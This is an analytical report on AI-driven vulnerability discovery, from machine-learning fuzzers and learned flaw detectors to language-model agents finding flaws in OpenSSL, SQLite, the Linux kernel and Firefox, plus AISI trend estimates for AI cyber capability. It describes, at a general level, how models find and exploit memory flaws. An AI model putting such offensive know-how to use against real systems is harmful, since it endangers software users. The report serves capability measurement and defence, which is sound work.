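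But a fuzzer that writes only correct files never tests the code that handles malformed ones. Godefroid and colleagues tried a method that occasionally replaced a character with the least likely alternative, in places where the network assigned a very high probability to its predicted character. With 30,000 files, this method reached 567,634 distinct instructions in the reader. Random changes to real PDF objects reached 564,195, so the gain from learning was only 0.6%. None of the main experiments found a bug, but a longer run of nearly five days, which made random changes to the network's output, found one. Microsoft had already fuzzed this reader for months and fixed the bugs it found, so one new bug is a better result than it sounds.

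Other researchers used learning to decide which parts of an input to change. *Not all bytes are equal* (2017) trained networks to predict the promising places in an input file. She, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *NEUZZ*, built a neural approximation of the program. A program's behaviour can change abruptly, so a search that follows a slope has none to follow. The picture viewer from the first section, for example, handles a caption of 64 bytes but overruns its memory at 65, and its behaviour at 50 or 60 gives no sign of the problem.

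The fuzzer NEUZZ trains a neural network to predict which branches of a program a given input will reach. The network's output changes smoothly as the input changes, so NEUZZ can calculate how much changing each byte should affect the predicted chance of reaching a particular branch. It alters the bytes with the largest effect, runs the real program on the modified inputs, and retrains the network on the results. Dongdong She and colleagues reported 31 previously unknown bugs in ten programs, and three times as much coverage as any of ten rival fuzzers in 24-hour runs.

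### Why a better fuzzer may only look better

In the same year, Klees and colleagues examined 32 papers that proposed improvements to fuzzing and found a problem with the evaluation in every one. To see how much these problems mattered, they used more than 50,000 hours of processor time to compare AFL with AFLFast, a modified version of it.

Two runs of the same fuzzer can differ so widely that chance alone could reverse a comparison between two fuzzers. On one program, a single run of AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and a single run of AFLFast found about 800, but over 30 runs the medians were 400 for AFL and nearly 1,250 for AFLFast. Nearly three-fifths of the papers appeared to compare single runs.

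The length of a run and the starting files also affected the comparison, so a researcher could honestly report that AFLFast was far better than AFL or no better at all. On a program that converts GIF images, AFLFast had found nearly 40 crashes after 13 hours and AFL had found none. After 24 hours, AFLFast had found 52 and AFL 39. On another program, AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashes when it started from an empty file. When both started from a small valid file, AFLFast found 24 and AFL found 23.

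Counting crashes was perhaps the worst habit in fuzzer evaluations. Many different inputs can trigger the same flaw, so fuzzers try to discard repeats, and AFL does this by comparing the route each input takes through the program. For one program, Klees and colleagues collected 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL classified as unique, then applied the program's later patches and found that nine of them fixed every crash. Other programs may be less extreme, but this result is a good reason to ask for a count of confirmed, separately repaired flaws whenever someone reports a large number of findings.

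Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller followed much of this advice when they retested NEUZZ in *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (2023). They compared NEUZZ and its successors with AFL and its descendant AFL++ on 23 programs, running each fuzzer 30 times per program for 24 hours a run. AFL reached more code than NEUZZ on 20 of the 23 programs. The researchers concluded that the original performance claims "do not hold".

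They also offered two reasons. NEUZZ trains its network only on branches that some earlier input has reached, so it cannot aim at unreached branches, which is what a fuzzer most needs to do. The earlier comparisons also passed every input to the program through a file, a slow method that holds back a fast conventional fuzzer more than a slow neural one. In 2024, NEUZZ's developers replied that the retest contained errors, and reported that NEUZZ beat AFL once they had corrected them. NEUZZ's advantage over AFL is therefore unsettled, but the dispute doesn't restore the original claim of a threefold gain over everything available. A practitioner choosing a fuzzer in 2022 would have compared NEUZZ with AFL++ anyway.

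Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, did better in a more modest role. A fuzzer constantly has to choose which seed to use and how to alter it. Some researchers treated this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds and has to divide the money between trying new machines and playing the one that has paid best so far. In fuzzing, the reward is new coverage. In tests by Nicolae and colleagues, Havoc-MAB, which chooses alterations this way, came first on eight of the 23 programs, and AFL++ came first on ten. That is a respectable result, although it fell short of the ranking Havoc-MAB's developers had reported. Other systems, such as FuzzerGym, apply reinforcement learning to fuzzing more generally.

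Nicolae and colleagues wrote in 2023 that practitioners did not widely use fuzzers based on machine learning. The standard engine is still the loop that AFL made popular, which mutates inputs and uses code coverage to decide which ones to keep. Machine learning has since become useful mostly outside that loop, with language models writing the test drivers.

### Teaching a model to recognise flawed code

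A learned detector is meant to do the same job as a static analyser, but it learns its rules from examples of flawed and sound code instead of getting them from an expert. To see how one is judged, suppose a detector examines 1,000 functions (named blocks of code in a program), 20 of which contain a flaw. It flags 30 functions, and 12 of those are flawed.

Precision is the share of flagged functions that are flawed, here 12 out of 30, or 40%. Recall is the share of flawed functions that the detector flags, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. The F1 score combines them:

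F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high, is 48% in this case. Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 verdicts that are correct, is much less informative. This detector makes 26 mistakes, so its accuracy is 97.4%, but a detector that never flags anything would score 98%.

Early systems predicted which parts of a program were likely to contain flaws. In 2007, Stephan Neuhaus and colleagues studied the code of Mozilla, the family of programs that includes Firefox, and found that vulnerable components tended to use similar libraries and functions. Their predictor identified about half of the vulnerable components, and about two-thirds of its predictions were right, which gives an F1 score of 57%. Later work added features such as code complexity and how often programmers had changed the code. Security teams can use such predictions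 to decide where to look first, but they still have to work out what the flaw is.

Li, Zou and colleagues (2018) designed *VulDeePecker* to avoid relying on features chosen by hand. The system starts from each call to a library function, such as the one that copies the caption in the picture viewer. It traces which other lines affect the data in that call and gathers them into a "code gadget". For the picture viewer, the gadget would include the lines that read the length number, set aside 64 bytes and copy the caption, but not the unrelated code between them. The system then replaces the programmer's variable and function names with neutral ones, splits the code into words and symbols, and converts each into a list of numbers. A neural network processes the sequence both forwards and backwards, because code before or after the call may make it unsafe, and classifies the gadget as vulnerable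 or not.

VulDeePecker scored an F1 of 93.4% on buffer errors in a US government collection that includes many artificial examples. It scored 80.8% on 266 samples from real products and wrongly flagged 22.9% of those without a vulnerability. Li and colleagues suspected that the drop came from having too little real code in the training data. They also ran the system on three products and detected four vulnerabilities missing from the US national database. The vendors had already quietly fixed all four in later versions, so the result was promising but included no zero-days.

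Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019), in *Devign*, objected that code isn't really a sequence. Devign turns each function into a graph whose points are pieces of the function's grammatical structure. Some links between points show which statement can run after which, others show where a variable gets its value and where the program next uses it, and others keep the order of the text. Each point starts with numbers that describe its piece of code, and the network updates them over six rounds using the numbers of neighbouring points. Information about the caption's length can therefore reach the copying line even if the two are far apart in the text. The network's last layers pick out useful features from all the points and produce a single verdict on the function.

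To train Devign, a team of four security researchers spent about 600 hours labelling changes to four large projects: the Linux kernel, QEMU, Wireshark and FFmpeg. Devign scored an F1 of 73.26% on the combined data and beat every other method in the comparison.

That score is less impressive than it looks, because about 47% of the functions in the data were labeled vulnerable. A detector that flagged every function would have a precision of 47% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of about 64%. In the Linux part of the data, 68% were labeled vulnerable, so flagging everything would score about 81%, compared with Devign's 85%.

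Zhou and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, in which only 10% of the functions were vulnerable. Devign's F1 fell to 27.25%, compared with the 18% that flagging every function would score. The three other learned detectors, one of them based on VulDeePecker's approach, scored between 16% and 18%, and three static analysers scored between 2% and 10%. So Devign had learned something useful, and its graphs seem to have helped, but most of its headline score came from the unusually high share of vulnerable functions in the data.

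### Wrong labels and copied samples

The labels were often wrong. Researchers usually build these datasets from commits, the recorded changes to a project's code. They find a commit that fixes a vulnerability and label the old version of every function it changed as vulnerable. But a programmer who fixes the caption overflow may also tidy up two neighbouring functions in the same commit, and the old versions of those functions are then labelled vulnerable too.

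In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) checked 50 functions labelled vulnerable in the public version of Devign's data, using three reviewers and a majority vote. They found that 24% of the labels were correct. A sample of 50 leaves a margin of error of about a dozen percentage points, so the true share is probably still well under half. Devign's labellers had judged whole commits by hand, and many of the commits they accepted fixed no security flaw. An earlier check of BigVul, another popular dataset, had found 25% of the vulnerable labels correct.

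Duplicate functions were another problem. In BigVul, 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in the test set also appeared in the training set, ignoring differences in spacing. In the CVEfixes dataset, the share was 18.9%. A model can classify these functions correctly by memorizing them. Researchers also tended to split their data at random, so a model might train on the repaired version of a function and then be tested on the older, flawed version. In practice, a model used to find new flaws can't be trained on code written later.

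Ding and colleagues built the PrimeVul dataset to avoid these problems. They labelled a function vulnerable only if it was the only function the fix changed, or if the official description of the flaw pointed to it. Checks of the two rules found 86% and 92% of the labels correct. They also removed the copies, trained on the oldest 80% of the commits and tested on the newest 10%. They then trained five code models (language models trained largely on program text) to detect flaws, using either the old dataset or the new one. The figures are F1 scores in per cent.

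| Model | Trained and tested on BigVul | Trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 64.93 | 5.82 | 19.70 |
| CodeBERT | 62.88 | 4.49 | 20.86 |
| UniXcoder | 65.46 | 1.94 | 21.43 |
| StarCoder2 | 68.26 | 3.09 | 18.05 |
| CodeGen2.5 | 67.30 | 1.91 | 19.61 |

Memorised copies and bad labels explain only part of this fall. Vulnerable functions are also rare in PrimeVul's test set, at 2.7%, and F1 tends to drop as flaws become rarer because the same false-alarm rate produces more false alarms for each correct detection. Flagging every function would score about 5% on this test set, yet four of the five models trained on BigVul scored less than that, and the fifth barely beat it. Training on PrimeVul raised the scores to around 20%, so models can learn something from cleaner data, but far less than the old results implied.

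The results in the last column are still poor for practical use. When Ding and colleagues allowed false alarms on no more than 0.5% of the sound functions, which is already a lot of alarms in a large codebase, the models trained on PrimeVul missed 89% to 92% of the flawed ones. They also tested the models on pairs of nearly identical functions, one flawed and one repaired. The best model judged both functions correctly in 3% of the pairs, and the models usually called both safe. This suggests that the models were responding to the general look of risky code rather than to the specific flaw.

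*LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025) supports this reading. A simple classifier that used only code metrics, basic measurements such as size and complexity, did almost as well as the paper's best fine-tuned model, with an F1 score of 20.32% compared with 20.69%. Random guessing scored about 4%.

These tests didn't include VulDeePecker or Devign themselves, and they came after 2022. But in 2020, Saikat Chakraborty and colleagues had already tested the leading deep-learning detectors of the time on more realistic data and found that their performance fell by more than half.

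### What still needed an expert in 2022

By 2022, finding memory errors that crash a program could fairly be called automated, provided someone had written a driver for the code being tested. Producing a proof of concept was automated too. Exploit writing was automated only in restricted settings. AEG handled only certain kinds of flaw, DARPA's contest used a simplified operating system, and Gollum had to start from a known flaw. The contest machines could also patch programs, but only those written for the contest.

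Before language models, experts still had to choose which code to examine, write most of the fuzz drivers, find logic flaws that don't cause crashes, judge severity, and chain several flaws to defeat the defences of a modern browser or operating system. Learned detectors changed little of this, and at best helped an expert decide which code to read first.

Finding many memory errors in C code is weak evidence of a leap in AI capability, because OSS-Fuzz had been doing so for years. Finding flaws that long, competent fuzzing had missed is stronger evidence. Similarly, a program that wrote an exploit unaided would have been notable in 2011, but writing one against a fully defended browser, with only the source code to start from, would have been far beyond what AEG, Mayhem or Gollum could do.

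## The baseline from 2023 to March 2026: language models and agents

In August 2023, the OSS-Fuzz team at Google announced that it was using a language model to write the small drivers that people had written by hand. Over the next two and a half years, developers handed more of the search to models, and in February 2026 one model found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. A fair assessment compares Mythos Preview with the systems at the end of that period, which could already do things that no fuzzer or learned detector could do in 2022.

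### Models that write fuzz drivers

Google (2024) divides the work on a driver into five steps. A developer drafts it, fixes whatever stops it compiling, runs it briefly to catch obvious mistakes, runs it for longer and works out the cause of each crash, and finally fixes the flaws. At first the model did only the first two steps. It received a simple prompt with a few fixed examples, and if the driver failed to compile, it tried again using the error messages. By January 2024, its drivers had reached new code in 160 projects, but for many others it never produced a working driver.

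Google then gave the model more information about each project, such as type definitions and existing unit tests, to make it less likely to invent details. It also let the model run its own drivers and sort through the resulting crashes. By November 2024, the model could do the first four steps. Its drivers had extended fuzzing in 272 C and C++ projects to more than 370,000 additional lines of code. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434.

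Fuzzing with these drivers uncovered 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that OSS-Fuzz had already fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One was in OpenSSL, the library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Google thinks this flaw was about twenty years old and that the existing human-written drivers could not have exposed it. The Hacker News (2024) reports a medium severity of 4.3 on the standard ten-point scale. Another was in cJSON, in a function that already had a human-written driver. A fuzzer can run every line of a function and still miss a flaw that appears only under particular settings, so a second driver for the same code can be worthwhile.

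A conventional fuzzer still found all the crashes. The model took over the human work of preparing the search and part of the work of reading the results. SC Media reports that all 26 vulnerabilities were found using code-bison, although Google's framework also supported the newer Gemini models, so this gain did not depend on the strongest model available. Google's account gives neither the cost per vulnerability nor the share of reports that were wrong. OSS-Fuzz had helped fix over 11,000 vulnerabilities by then, so 26 was a small addition, but the older drivers had missed all of them.

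### A known bug as a starting point

Project Naptime, Glazunov and Brand's framework of June 2024, was an early attempt to let a model do the research itself. It beat the previous best results on CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests from Meta. It then developed into Big Sleep, a collaboration between Google's Project Zero and Google DeepMind whose agent could browse source code and run a program in a debugger. According to Project Zero, the agent's first extensive test on real software was in 2024, on the widely used database engine SQLite.

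The team collected recent changes to SQLite, removed the trivial ones by hand, and gave the agent a change with the programmer's description of it. They asked the agent to look for related problems that the change had left unfixed. This is much easier than an open-ended search, because the agent starts with a place to look and a theory of what might be wrong, which the team put as "there is probably another similar one somewhere". Attackers work this way too, and the team chose this approach partly because they kept seeing attacks on flaws similar to ones already patched.

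In the successful run, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro, the agent began with a large change to how SQLite plans queries. It tried to adapt the test that came with the change, found that its copy of SQLite lacked an extension the test needed, and searched the code for a built-in feature to use instead. The new test crashed the program, but because of a slightly different bug from the one it was meant to trigger. A field that normally holds a column number could also hold −1, and one function didn't handle that value, so it could write just before the start of a block of memory. The agent described the problem vaguely before the crash but explained it well afterwards. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before it reached an official release.

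OSS-Fuzz had missed the flaw because its build of SQLite left out the relevant extension. The team then ran AFL on a build that included it and found nothing in 150 processor-hours. They acknowledged that AFL is a poor choice for a language like SQL, where most random changes produce nonsense, and thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as their agent. They believed theirs was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software, though OSS-Fuzz had reported its OpenSSL flaw a few weeks earlier.

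The SQLite result is good evidence that an agent could find a software vulnerability in 2024. The team didn't publish the cost or the number of failed runs, so the result doesn't show that an agent could do this often.

### Planted and real flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (2023 to 2025) succeeded its 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge and replaced that contest's specially written programs with real open-source software in C and Java. Competing systems had to find flaws, produce proofs of concept and write patches, but did not have to write exploits. The organisers wrote most of the flaws themselves and planted them in the code. They modelled these flaws on old vulnerabilities but made them new, so that a language model could not have read about them during training.

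At the semifinal in August 2024, the systems together found 22 of the 59 planted flaws and patched 15, according to DARPA (2024). They also found one real bug in SQLite, which gave the Big Sleep team the idea of testing their agent on SQLite.

Seven teams reached the final a year later. Their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, each with up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43. DARPA first put the number of planted flaws at 70 and later corrected it. The 43 patches cover 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 found, although the announcement describes the 68% as a share of the flaws identified.

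The share of planted flaws found rose from 37% to 86% in a year, but better AI was only one of the causes. The flaws were different, the teams had another year to work on their systems, and the semifinal had run those systems in a tightly restricted environment. The semifinal also let teams submit patches only for flaws their own systems had found.

DARPA counted 18 real flaws in the final and 11 patches for them. The maintainers had found and fixed one of the 18 in parallel. In *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later analysed the teams' code and the competition's database, and counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches. Many of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning Team Atlanta. That gave them an interest in the contest's reputation, but their analysis is fairly unflattering.

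They ran an ordinary parallel fuzzer on the planted flaws for up to six hours at a time, using only the drivers that could reach a flaw. It found 34 of the 63 flaws, 30 of the 40 in C and 4 of the 23 in Java. The competing systems found 22 that it missed. Nearly all of these systems also ran a similar fuzzer, and one that added only language models to its fuzzer still beat the ordinary one, so the models were probably the main reason the systems found those 22. Several of the 22 needed an input in a strict format, or one that would still trigger the flaw after the program had decompressed or decoded it. A model can work out such requirements by reading the code.

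So the 22 flaws are a better measure of what language models added than the headline 54. But 15 of the 22 came from challenges that gave the system a recent change to inspect, so the models, as with Big Sleep, did best when they had a hint about where to look.

DARPA published a cost of about $152 per task. According to the slides in its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a task was any successful submission, which could be a proof of concept, a patch, a verdict on a static-analysis alert, or a bundle that linked these together. One flaw could produce several tasks, so the cost per flaw was higher. The teams spent $359,000 altogether, $82,000 of it on language models. The total comes to about $5,000 for each of the 54 planted and 18 real flaws that DARPA counted. A single system might have spent less per flaw, because the total includes the cost of several teams finding the same flaw.

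The patches were less reliable than the discoveries. Zhang and colleagues gave two patching agents, both running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a proof of concept for each planted flaw. Human reviewers rejected 20 of 53 patches from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other, although all had passed every automatic check. Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, the mistake CSET warned about. Among the finalists, 84% of Team Atlanta's patches were correct, but for two other teams the share was below a third.

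The systems also made mistakes when they judged other tools' reports. The organisers sent out 13 static-analysis alerts, five of them false, and Team Atlanta's system accepted two of the false ones as real. Of two systems that relied on a language model's assessment, one judged ten of the 13 alerts correctly and the other nine.

Many points went to whichever system kept running. The second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through, and another crashed after producing more than 1,200 proofs of concept for one flaw. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which team had the best AI. The finalists later worked on real software, for which DARPA offered them bonuses, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026.

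### How often a single attempt succeeds

DARPA pooled the results of seven systems, and Big Sleep's developers described one success. Neither shows what a security team can expect from one run of one model. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) gives the run counts that others left out. Sean Heelan, who had earlier worked on the exploit-writing systems SHRIKE and Gollum, gave OpenAI's model o3 code from the Linux kernel and asked it to find flaws. He used no agent, scaffold or tools, so o3 could only read the code and write a report.

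The code belonged to ksmbd, the part of the kernel that shares files over a network. Heelan had already found a use-after-free there by hand. In this kind of flaw, a program keeps using memory after freeing it, and an attacker may be able to control what is stored there next. Heelan selected about 3,300 lines of code containing everything needed to recognise the flaw, explained what the software did, and told o3 to look for use-after-free errors.

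In 100 runs, o3 found the flaw 8 times, reported no bug 66 times and produced 28 false positives. These figures add up to 102, probably because some runs gave more than one report. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it. If o3 and Sonnet 3.7 were equally good, a gap as wide as 8 to 3 would occur by chance about one time in five, so that comparison is weak evidence of progress. The gap between o3 and Sonnet 3.5 is much harder to explain by chance.

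Even an 8% success rate is useful, because 36 runs of o3 on this code would have a 95% chance of producing at least one correct report. Someone would also have to read about ten false reports, with no automatic way to tell them from the correct ones.

Heelan then gave the model a larger sample of about 12,000 lines of code. It found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs, but another report described a flaw he had not known about. When one connection logged a user off, the kernel freed the memory holding that user's details, even though a second connection might still be using it. The kernel's maintainers fixed this flaw, which is the CVE in his title. Heelan put the ratio of good reports to bad at about 1 to 50.

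The human contribution was large, since Heelan chose the target, the code and the type of flaw, then read the reports. The flaw o3 found was also closely related to the one he was testing it on. Still, he learned from some of o3's reports that the fix he had proposed for the original flaw was inadequate. He concluded that with o3, language models had made "a leap forward in their ability to reason about code". He published this in May 2025, nearly eleven months before Anthropic also announced a leap. He did not publish the cost.

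XBOW, a start-up, handled false positives differently by testing live websites, where a program can often confirm a flaw by triggering it. If the agent reported that an attacker could run a script in a visitor's browser, for instance, XBOW's software opened the page in a real browser and checked whether the script ran. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW, says in NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* that there are "lots of good reasons not to trust language models" when they report a vulnerability.

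Companies use HackerOne to invite outsiders to report security flaws, often for a reward. In June 2025, The Star's *One of the best hackers in the US is an AI bot* (2025) reported that the AI agent XBOW had topped HackerOne's US leaderboard, which ranks people by the number and importance of the flaws they report. A HackerOne co-founder said no company's AI product had done so before. The agent worked without access to the websites' source code, but XBOW's staff helped interpret each company's rules and reviewed every report before sending it.

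XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* claims that the companies confirmed every submission, but its own figures contradict this. Of nearly 1,060 reports, the companies had resolved 130 and accepted 303 more as valid. They had marked 208 as duplicates, 209 as "informative" (a label for reports that call for no action), and 36 as not applicable. Most of the rest were still awaiting a decision. Of the 886 reports with an outcome, about 49% described new flaws that the companies accepted, 23% repeated something already reported, and 28% were neither. Some of that last group were real flaws that the companies' rules excluded, so the false-positive rate was below 28%.

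Those are respectable results for tests on live systems, but the ranking also depends on volume, and XBOW could scan thousands of web applications at the same time, which no human competitor can do. First place shows that an AI system could find common web flaws cheaply enough to compete at scale, though XBOW didn't give a cost per finding. It doesn't show that the agent was more skilled than lower-ranked people on any single target.

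### New flaws in OpenSSL and Firefox

Finding many flaws across many websites is quite different from finding new ones in OpenSSL, a library that experts have studied for decades. AISLE, a security start-up, began analysing OpenSSL with its AI system in August 2025. That autumn, AISLE (2025) announced that the system had found three of the four OpenSSL vulnerabilities with CVE entries so far that year. OpenSSL published twelve more on 27 January 2026, and AISLE said it had found all of them. Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, approvingly quotes the company's claim to have found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities with 2025 CVE numbers, and 15 in total.

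OpenSSL's maintainers keep their own list of vulnerabilities and who found them, so this claim is easier to check than most. For one of the twelve, OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits two AISLE researchers and a finder from another organisation, Metadust. AISLE's system therefore wasn't the only finder of that flaw, but the maintainers accepted the flaw as real and rated its severity moderate.

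Some of the flaws dated back to 1998, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws*, so OSS-Fuzz had missed them with both human-written and AI-written drivers. Ten of the twelve were rated low severity, one moderate and one high, according to the security blog HackingPassion. The list of credits leaves out any false reports that AISLE's staff or the maintainers discarded, so it can't be used to estimate a false-positive rate. AISLE's large share of the year's entries could partly mean that it was searching much harder than anyone else.

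OpenSSL's next security release came on 7 April 2026, the day of the Mythos Preview announcement. It fixed seven flaws, five of which AISLE had reported. Fort says in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that AISLE and Anthropic found one of the flaws independently. So at least one other company's system was already finding new flaws in the same heavily tested library when Anthropic announced its leap.

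The other main results came from an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026. Anthropic said the model had found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source software. The company also said the model needed no task-specific tools, scaffold or specialised prompts (The Hacker News, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's researchers told it to find security flaws in chosen software and left the method to the model. VentureBeat reports that people inside and outside the company reviewed each candidate flaw before reporting it to the maintainers.

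Both the total of 500 and the description "high-severity" come from Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) describes three examples. Two were buffer overflows, one in a program for reading smart cards and the other in a program for GIF images. The third could crash Ghostscript, a program for handling PDF files, and another expert might well rate a crash as less severe. Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher whom Willison (2026) quoted that week, disagreed with readers who took the announcement for advertising. He argued that vulnerability research suits language models unusually well, because there are many public examples to learn from and a program can quickly test each guess.

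The Firefox results are better evidence because Mozilla judged them. Anthropic chose Firefox because it is complicated and well tested. The company reported in March 2026 that Opus 4.6 first reproduced many old Firefox flaws, but said the model might have partly relied on memory, since its training data could have included descriptions of them. Anthropic then avoided this problem by asking the model to find new flaws in the current version.

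After twenty minutes, the model reported a use-after-free in Firefox's JavaScript engine. By the time three Anthropic researchers had confirmed and submitted it, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk, including crashes that might not affect security.

By the end, the model had scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files, and Anthropic had submitted 112 reports. They contained 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. Those 14 equal almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in Firefox in all of 2025. Mozilla had asked for crashes of uncertain importance and fixed most of them, so the other 90 reports weren't all false positives.

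The researchers attribute some of this success to "task verifiers", tools that let the agent check immediately whether it has achieved its goal. A crash, for example, can confirm a memory flaw. XBOW had the same advantage with websites, which helps explain why both systems produced a better ratio of good reports to bad than Heelan got from o3 without tools. A stronger model is another likely reason, but the published results don't separate the two effects.

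### The state of the art in March 2026

Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4.6 could exploit the Firefox flaws it had found. The model had to use a flaw to read and write a file on the target machine, as a real attacker might. Anthropic ran the test several hundred times from different starting points and spent about $4,000. The model succeeded with two of the flaws, and only in an environment from which the researchers had removed some of the browser's defences, most importantly the sandbox, which limits what an attacker can do after taking over part of the browser. Anthropic called the exploits crude and estimated that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one.

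| Date | System | Target | Human role | Discovery or exploit | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2024 | AI Cyber Challenge semifinal | Open-source C and Java projects | Organisers planted the flaws | Discovery and patching: 22 planted flaws and 1 real | Organisers checked the results |
| Sept–Nov 2024 | Model-written drivers for OSS-Fuzz | 272 C and C++ projects | Google built the framework; people fixed the flaws | Discovery, by a conventional fuzzer: 26 flaws | OpenSSL fixed its flaw, which has a CVE entry |
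| Oct 2024 | Big Sleep (successor to Naptime) | SQLite | Chose the target and the past changes to start from | Discovery: 1 flaw | SQLite's developers fixed it the same day |
| May 2025 | o3, used by Heelan | Linux kernel file sharing | Chose the code and type of flaw; read the reports | Discovery: 1 new flaw | Kernel fix and CVE entry |
| June 2025 | XBOW | Live websites on HackerOne | Helped select targets; reviewed every report | Discovery, with the flaw triggered as proof | Companies accepted 433 reports |
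| Aug 2025 | AI Cyber Challenge final | Open-source C and Java projects | Organisers planted flaws and supplied fuzz drivers; no help during the run | Discovery and patching: 54 planted flaws and 18 to 25 real | Organisers scored the planted flaws |
| Autumn 2025–Jan 2026 | AISLE | OpenSSL | AISLE calls the analysis autonomous; its staff appear in the credits | Discovery: 15 flaws | OpenSSL published the flaws and credits AISLE |
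| Feb 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Open-source libraries | Set the goal; reviewed the candidates | Discovery: more than 500 flaws | The total is Anthropic's own |
| Feb 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Firefox | Chose the target; checked the early finds | Discovery: 22 flaws | Mozilla rated 14 as high severity |
| Mar 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Firefox without its sandbox | Supplied the flaws | Exploit: 2 flaws | Anthropic's own test |

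By March 2026, AI systems from at least three organisations had found previously unknown flaws in software that people had fuzzed and reviewed for years, and the maintainers had confirmed many of them. The models also needed less help than before. Big Sleep had started from a past change and o3 from a few thousand carefully chosen lines, whereas Opus 4.6 worked through thousands of Firefox files. A report that Mythos Preview had found more flaws in OpenSSL or Firefox would therefore be little evidence of a leap by itself. It would need to include the number and severity of the flaws, and the cost of finding them, to allow comparison with the results of AISLE and Opus 4.6.

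There was much more room for improvement in exploitation. Most of these projects never asked their systems to write a full exploit, so the table's single row on exploitation partly reflects what people chose to test. But Anthropic did ask Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws it had found itself, and the model almost always failed, even with the sandbox removed. A model that could regularly write working exploits for a browser with all its defences on would go well beyond anything in this record.

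On 6 March 2026, a month before the Mythos Preview announcement, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than exploiting them, but that the gap was unlikely to last very long, given the rate of progress. An AI company can see how its unreleased models are doing, so this forecast is not good evidence that an outsider with only the public record would have expected the same.

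## Measuring a jump against the trend in benchmark scores

A month after that forecast, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's results on the same Firefox test. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview produced 181. Measuring that gap against the trend requires scores from several companies' models over time and a way to convert the newest score into months of progress.

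The doubling formula given earlier doesn't work directly on percentages, because they stop at 100. For security, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) instead converts scores into the length of task a model can complete, and Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index.

### AISI's time horizon for security tasks

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes human experts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures time horizons on narrow tasks, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of these tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then used each model's success rates on tasks of different lengths to find the length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time.

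AISI would expect Claude Sonnet 4.5 to succeed four times out of five on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The model itself may take more or less time.

AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. This is low compared with the up to 100 million it allows in its larger simulations, but it keeps new results comparable with old ones. Recent models benefit most from extra tokens, so the limit probably makes recent progress look slower than it was.

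AISI estimates the trend by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. When any single model was left out, the second estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which both appeared in April, had horizons well above both trends.

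The size of a jump depends heavily on the trend it is measured against. Suppose the best horizon rises from 16 minutes to 4 hours in 7 months, a 15-fold increase, or 3.9 doublings. If the trend is one doubling every 4.7 months, that increase would take about 18 months, so the new model is about 11 months ahead. With a doubling time of 8 months, it would take about 31 months, which puts the model 24 months ahead. Even doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months give leads ranging from 9 to 12.5 months.

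In February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI almost halved its November estimate of the doubling time. The jump would look much larger against the November trend than against the February one. The February estimate is the better baseline because it includes newer models, but a trend that has just changed this much is not very secure.

AISI doesn't say how many months ahead the two models were, and that would be hard to work out from its tasks. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. If a model passes every long task, the test can't show how long a task must be before the model starts to fail. AISI also has few human timings for these six tasks. Its results are therefore good evidence that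 both models beat the trend, but they give only a weak estimate of the margin.

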